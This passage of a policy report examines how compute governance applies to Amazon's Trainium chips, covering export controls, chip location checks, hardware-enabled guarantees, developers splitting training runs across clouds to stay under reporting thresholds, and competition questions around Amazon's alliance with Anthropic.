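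The license requirement doesn't cover a chip that goes to Indiana and stays there, since it applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling, has the same limit. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), chips sent to a foreign country would need, within a year of enactment, a security mechanism to reveal whether someone had diverted them.

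The mechanism could be an inspection, a written assurance from the company or a "ping" location check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometers away. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's demands potentially infeasible. However, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia staff told him they could meet the demands.

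In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but it was still being considered for inclusion in the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee's chair had just backed a set of chip measures for the defense bill. A location check would add little to what Amazon knows about machines in its own buildings, but it could give a government evidence other than Amazon's word.

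### Checks built into the hardware

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware that would let a developer prove what it had or hadn't done with its chips while keeping its code and data secret. A small "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator and check its work against agreed rules, for example by counting the FLOP in a training run. A sealed enclosure would reveal any tampering or, in a stricter version, permanently disable the chip in response.

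There are several ways to add this to an accelerator. Building it into the chip is the most secure, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier work. A separate device could go into existing servers sooner, perhaps in place of the card that connects an accelerator to its network. New firmware, the low-level code inside the chip, would be faster still, but it generally needs the manufacturer's help because secure chips reject firmware without the manufacturer's digital signature. Ordinary software is the easiest to install but also the least secure.

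Amazon designs Trainium and the networking hardware around it, and it owns the servers, so it could update the installed fleet on its own. Nvidia would have to coordinate such an update with the cloud companies that own its chips. Building checks into the chip itself would take longer. Amazon has already published performance targets for Trainium4, so a major addition to the design would probably have to wait for a later generation.

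The same arrangement makes the results hard for outsiders to trust. Amazon would write the checking code, hold the signing key, guard the building and report the results, and it sells compute to the developers being checked. Petrie and Aarne think a cloud provider could serve as a trusted intermediary for domestic regulation, but they doubt that rival countries would all trust any one company or agency with such access. Their design therefore requires open-source components, outside audits, and updates that take effect only when a set group of parties approves them. Amazon could adopt all of these, though it would then move somewhat more slowly.

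International registers face a related problem. Sastry and colleagues suggest a registry in which chip producers and sellers report each transfer, but it would miss chips that are never transferred. A register of clusters would work better for Trainium. A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would have countries declare and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. One Trainium2 UltraServer, which has 64 chips, exceeds that threshold, with the computing power of about 42 H100s. No such register exists, and one on that scale would need inspectors in many buildings.

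### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Amazon plans to start selling Trainium systems in late 2027 for use in customers' own data centers. DeSantis, who runs the chip business, said at a Paris conference in June 2026 that the company was in talks with possible buyers. He did not name them but pointed to growing demand outside the United States for locally controlled computing, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026). Jassy confirmed the plan on the October earnings call.

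The late 2027 start date is the firmest part of Amazon's plan to sell Trainium directly to customers. Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026) notes that Amazon has announced no buyer, price or order size. The other details come from a Bloomberg report, which TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) relays. Amazon would first sell complete, ready-to-use systems and may later sell Graviton processors. Its engineers are testing Trainium in data centers that AWS didn't build and with different kinds of networking equipment. DeSantis has brought back Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's corporate business, to plan the sales effort.

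DeSantis expects supply from TSMC to be the main constraint. AWS's own capacity is booked through most of 2027, and Amazon can't rent out the chips it sells, so the first sales may be small.

As long as Amazon only rents out Trainium chips, one company knows where each chip is and who is using it, and can cut that customer off. After a sale, the buyer takes over this role. If the buyer trains its own models, the regulator has no cloud provider to check with, and the buyer's own report may be the only record of a training run. If the buyer rents the chips out, it becomes a cloud provider itself, perhaps with far fewer staff than AWS to check customers. Either way, the regulator has to deal with each buyer separately, including anyone who buys the machines secondhand.

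Many companies could afford to be such a buyer. Five Trainium3 UltraServers, which hold 720 chips in total, exceed the 12 million threshold in the remote-access rule. TechSpot cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 per Trainium3 chip, less than half the estimate for a comparable Nvidia product. At that price, the 720 chips would cost $14 million to $18 million, not including the rest of the equipment.

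If Amazon sold Trainium systems, export controls would restrict more transfers. Amazon can send Trainium to its own site in Malaysia without a license under the new country rule, but a Malaysian company would generally need one to receive the same machine. Location checks would also have a clearer purpose, because Amazon would no longer hold the chips. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act in December 2026 with its one-year deadline intact, the requirement would take effect at about the same time as buyers receive the first Trainium systems. Sales would also produce invoices and export filings that outsiders could count.

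### Ways around a compute threshold

A developer can divide a training run among many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In distributed training, one company coordinates several data centers, as Amazon and Anthropic can do with Project Rainier. In decentralized training, many participants contribute chips over the internet and nobody is in overall control.

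Both usually give each site a copy of the model and a share of the data, then combine what the copies have learned. Newer methods combine the copies' learning far less often, in some cases cutting the necessary communication by a factor of about 500. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, a decentralized model, synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

A developer could use these methods to hide a run by splitting it among cloud providers. On the same assumptions as before, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 48,000 Trainium2 chips. If ten providers each supplied a tenth, each would see a customer using about 10²⁵ FLOP, well below California's threshold. The developer would have the same legal duty, since the threshold applies to all the compute behind a model, but the run would be less likely to be noticed. Kryś and colleagues think that providers could detect such splitting from traffic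 patterns if they shared information, but providers have little system for doing so.

They also argue that compute remains important because these methods change where the chips can be located without reducing how many a frontier model needs. The decentralized training runs they describe produced models with around 10 billion parameters, which performed worse than conventionally trained models of similar size. For now, the objection applies more strongly to monitoring by cloud providers than to the thresholds themselves.

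Better algorithms are a slower but more certain problem. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the American thresholds. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that the companies with the most compute benefit from the same improvements, so they will usually reach a dangerous capability first. A threshold can then catch the first model with that capability but miss later ones that need less compute. Lawmakers have allowed for some of this, since the Commission can change its threshold or designate a model below it, and California's Department of Technology must regularly recommend updates to the state's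 definitions.

These laws fit Trainium worst when it is used for inference, which has been much of its work. A model can often solve harder problems when it uses more compute to reason before answering, but none of the laws counts the compute used to serve customers. SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning, and the AI Act counts work done to improve a model before release, so the reinforcement learning rollouts that Anthropic runs on Trainium should count toward the total. Regulators could test models with generous amounts of reasoning time, and a cloud operator can see how many chips a customer devotes to inference, but training FLOP would still not be a good measure of what a finished model can do.

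### Limits on the model instead of the chips

OpenAI has proposed measuring the model directly. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on November 30 for AI developers to agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

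perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Splitting a run among several clouds wouldn't get around such a limit, nor would a more efficient algorithm, because the test applies to the result.

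Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. The last point is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and a model can get much better at those without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, like a count of pretraining FLOP, can therefore miss gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would also require outsiders to test unreleased models, and inspecting Amazon's data centers would not give them that access.

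## Do alliances such as Amazon's with Anthropic concentrate control over who can train the most capable models?

Alliances such as Amazon's with Anthropic do, to some extent, concentrate control over who can train the most capable models. Amazon has leverage over Anthropic as its supplier, lender and competitor, but it has no ordinary vote in the company, and Anthropic buys from several other suppliers. Such alliances also leave newcomers little capacity to rent for the next year or so, because a few developers have reserved so much of it. There is less evidence that cloud companies set out to exclude anyone, and the competition authorities that examined Amazon's deal took no action against it.

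Evidence that a cloud company has gained power over the developer it supplies is not evidence that the two are shutting others out, and vice versa. The company can gain that power without harming other developers, and the two can shut others out while dealing with each other as equals.

### What ties Anthropic to Amazon

In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it must generally pay the difference. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't remedy it.

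Amazon also invested $5 billion in Anthropic when it announced the agreement, and said it might invest up to $20 billion more. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts the further financing at up to $15 billion, based on Anthropic's October filing for its initial public offering (IPO). The $5 billion difference may be an installment that Amazon has already paid. Amazon releases the money in installments of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under the companies' commercial agreements, which rewards Anthropic for expanding on Amazon's machines. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the capacity figures in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the milestones are.

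Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic when the shares began trading in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, valued the stake at about $161 billion. Amazon had invested roughly $18 billion. Amazon also holds convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%. It can convert them only while it owns no more than 12% of Anthropic. Amazon may waive that cap but chose not to for the IPO. Published accounts don't explain how a 14.6% stake fits with a 12% cap, though the two percentages may use different share counts.

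None of these shares gives Amazon an ordinary vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate class of non-voting stock held mainly by business partners. A company organized by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the board. Amazon therefore can't vote to change what Anthropic trains, and any power it has comes from the contracts.

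### How Amazon could use its position

Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warned that they might prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". According to The Decoder, Amazon agreed early in 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic also warned that its suppliers might learn enough about its operations and computing needs to help them plan how to compete with it.

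Companies list a wide range of risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings describe how Amazon could harm Anthropic and are not evidence that it has.

The warning about competing plans became more concrete in December 2026, when Amazon released its Ergo model. DeSantis oversees both the people who build Amazon's models and the chip designers who work with Anthropic's engineers. No public evidence shows that Amazon used anything it learned from Anthropic to build Ergo. Ergo also isn't yet a close rival to Claude. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

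Anthropic also reaches many of its customers through Amazon. Sales through the three big clouds' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon's own share is smaller than the combined 44%. The cloud companies keep a fee on each sale and can see some of Anthropic's prices and terms.

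Using this leverage would also hurt Amazon. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments equal about 19% of the $578 billion in future revenue that AWS had under contract at the end of September 2026. Depriving Anthropic of chips would also reduce the value of Amazon's stake in the company. Amazon's interests could change if its own models improved enough to replace Claude on Bedrock, or if OpenAI became the more valuable customer.

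### Anthropic's other suppliers

Anthropic has large commitments to at least three other suppliers of computing capacity:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a material breach and doesn't remedy it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't remedy it |
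| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | For such a breach, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice after early 2027 |

The SpaceXAI amount is a maximum, while the others are minimums. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, and it runs some of its work on AMD's GPUs.

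Press reports give different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments. The October 26 filing left the total blank, so reporters added up the contracts themselves. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted as much as $750 billion by including chip leases. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) that Anthropic's own total was $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10. Much of the apparent growth since October therefore comes from different ways of counting.

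Some of that money may not be spent. About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total depended on conditions or came with a right to terminate, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). Amazon's minimum is about 12% of the November 10 total. Spread evenly, it comes to $11 billion a year, a little over a quarter of Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic may spend more than the minimum.

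Anthropic could soon pay SpaceXAI more than it pays Amazon. It expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which it expected in December 2026. That is more than three times its average minimum payment to Amazon. But SpaceXAI also builds competing models, and it has the same right to leave on 90 days' notice. Amazon's long contract restricts Anthropic but may also make its supply of computing power more secure.

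Anthropic has written software that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs or AMD GPUs across different clouds. In the filing, it calls the result a "single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). That probably overstates how easily work can move, because each kind of chip needs its own tuning. Trainium also probably supplied over half of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. If Amazon withdrew those chips, the software would help only if other suppliers had spare capacity, and few do. Having several suppliers helps Anthropic most when it negotiates its next contract.

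Anthropic also plans to rely less on cloud companies through an initiative called Anthropic Direct. Partners will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Rijo counts $161.2 billion in equipment leases from Broadcom to Anthropic, a figure that probably overlaps with Forlini's. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes that normally carry 9% interest. At least some of the equipment is probably TPUs, which Google designs and Broadcom supplies, so Anthropic would still depend on Google's chip designs.

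The IPO has made Anthropic less dependent on Amazon's money. Anthropic sold shares in an offering worth about $93.5 billion and raised another $26 billion in a private placement (Anthropic, 2026). A small part of the offering's proceeds went to existing shareholders, but the rest is several times the $15 billion that Amazon can still provide.

A fall in demand would be more dangerous. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use with little or no notice, while its compute bills stay fixed. It spent about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If revenue fell sharply, Anthropic would have to ask its suppliers for easier terms, and Amazon could demand something in return.

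### Whether the alliances shut other developers out

Alliances could exclude a new developer if capacity is scarce, existing partners have reserved it, and the newcomer cannot get capacity elsewhere. There is good evidence that capacity is scarce. Customers have booked AWS's capacity for most of 2027, and Amazon described Trainium3 as nearly fully subscribed in early 2026. Anthropic expects about half of its $900.9 billion in commitments to fall before the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

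A few buyers also hold most of the large contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion for OpenAI, $671.5 billion for Anthropic, and $70.9 billion for Microsoft, the third largest. Amazon's contracts to supply OpenAI and Anthropic total $248 billion.

The two companies' 89% share is of signed contracts rather than installed chips. Their share of the compute running at the end of 2025 was far smaller, perhaps 15 to 20%. The 89% figure also counts some contracts at their maximum value. It excludes the data centers that Google and Meta build for their own models, as well as developers that pay for small amounts of capacity month by month.

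It is also unclear how much these contracts reduce the computing power available to other developers. Amazon might never have built the Indiana campus without Anthropic as a customer, in which case Anthropic's use of it takes nothing from rivals. But TSMC can make only so many chips in a given year, so a large order for one developer can leave fewer for the rest. This second effect probably matters more in the short run. Over five or ten years, large orders give TSMC and its suppliers a reason to build more factories.

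Cost may be a bigger barrier to newcomers than Amazon refusing to supply them with chips. A newcomer would struggle to match Anthropic's spending of nearly $10 billion a quarter even if Amazon offered it every chip it wanted. A single training run is more affordable, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days would need only about 3% of the Trainium2 chips that Amazon had in February 2026, though a frontier developer also needs chips for experiments.

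In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West argue that companies that sell computing power and also compete in AI can favor their own products and partners. They see this position as a problem in itself and propose separating the two businesses. On this view, a regulator needn't wait for Amazon to refuse a customer, because a developer that depends on Amazon may already avoid challenging it.

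Defenders of the alliances argue that cloud investment created competition. Anthropic had little revenue in 2023 and could hardly have paid for frontier training without outside money, so there might otherwise be one fewer frontier developer. This defense is weaker now that Anthropic can raise tens of billions of dollars from other investors. It also doesn't explain why the investor should be the supplier as well.

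Trainium adds competition in chips, since a developer that can switch to it can bargain with Nvidia over price. But for now, only Amazon's cloud customers can use Trainium, and the largest of them have reserved much of the supply.

Amazon's work with OpenAI is weaker evidence of openness. It shows that Amazon doesn't supply Anthropic exclusively, but OpenAI was already one of the largest developers. Supplying both companies also makes Amazon more important to frontier AI development as a whole. Amazon's refusal to let two customers take all of its Graviton capacity is a better sign of openness, although Graviton chips aren't AI chips.

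Open-weight developers provide the best evidence that such alliances don't shut out other developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The Rundown AI reports that it also beat Ergo on two coding tests. Amazon owns far more chips than Moonshot can use, so owning compute isn't enough to produce the better model. However, the best open-weight models are still some months behind the strongest closed ones. Moonshot is also backed by a cloud company. Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot.

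### What competition authorities found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. The inquiry was an industry study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, found that the cloud companies had gained rights to equity and a share of revenue, as well as some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services.

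FTC staff wrote that the partnerships could limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lack. Anthropic's 2026 filings support the concerns about switching and sensitive information as risks to Anthropic. They contain much less information about access to computing power and engineers, which is the concern that affects other developers. In their report, the staff found no violation and ordered no changes.

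In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered the narrower question of whether it could review Amazon's investment in Anthropic as a merger. It decided in September that it could not, because Anthropic's annual UK revenue didn't exceed £70 million and the two companies together didn't reach the required 25% share of supply. The CMA therefore didn't have to decide whether Amazon had gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers. Amazon and Anthropic had said that Amazon had no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to observe its meetings.

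The CMA's decision was about jurisdiction, so it doesn't show that the alliance is harmless. The revenue test might well come out differently today. The UK has raised the threshold to £100 million, but Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and UK revenue of less than half a percent of that would be enough. The CMA would still have to show that Amazon has material influence over Anthropic. Amazon's lack of votes would count against that, but British law also lets the CMA consider commercial and financial dependence.

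Neither authority appears to have brought a case over the alliance since then. A separate CMA inquiry concluded in July 2025 that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power in British cloud services. It recommended that the CMA consider investigating both companies under a newer law that lets the regulator set rules for a company's conduct. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it opened its inquiry, said in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create the kind of deep conflicts that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reports.

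Any new inquiry would need access to confidential contracts. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's November 10 prospectus with its partners' securities filings and identified 18 relationships, but both sides named only four. Amazon's was one of them, but the two companies' valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

### Market power and control of advanced AI

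Competition authorities look for market power, which is the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing much business to rivals. The wider worry is that a few people could decide how the world develops and uses very capable AI. Strong competition doesn't remove this worry, because five frontier developers could cut prices every month and still be the only organizations able to train such models.

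The remedies differ too. Separating AWS from Amazon's model business would address Anthropic's fear that its supplier might favor Ergo. But it wouldn't make frontier training cheaper, add another frontier developer, or change who controls Anthropic, whose founders and trust have more say over Claude than Amazon does.

Publicly funded computing could help more developers train large models, and open-weight releases already let more people use them. But the case for regulating AI through compute depends partly on there being only a few suppliers and developers to supervise. If many more organizations could train frontier models, no single company would have as much control, but regulators would have more developers to find and check.
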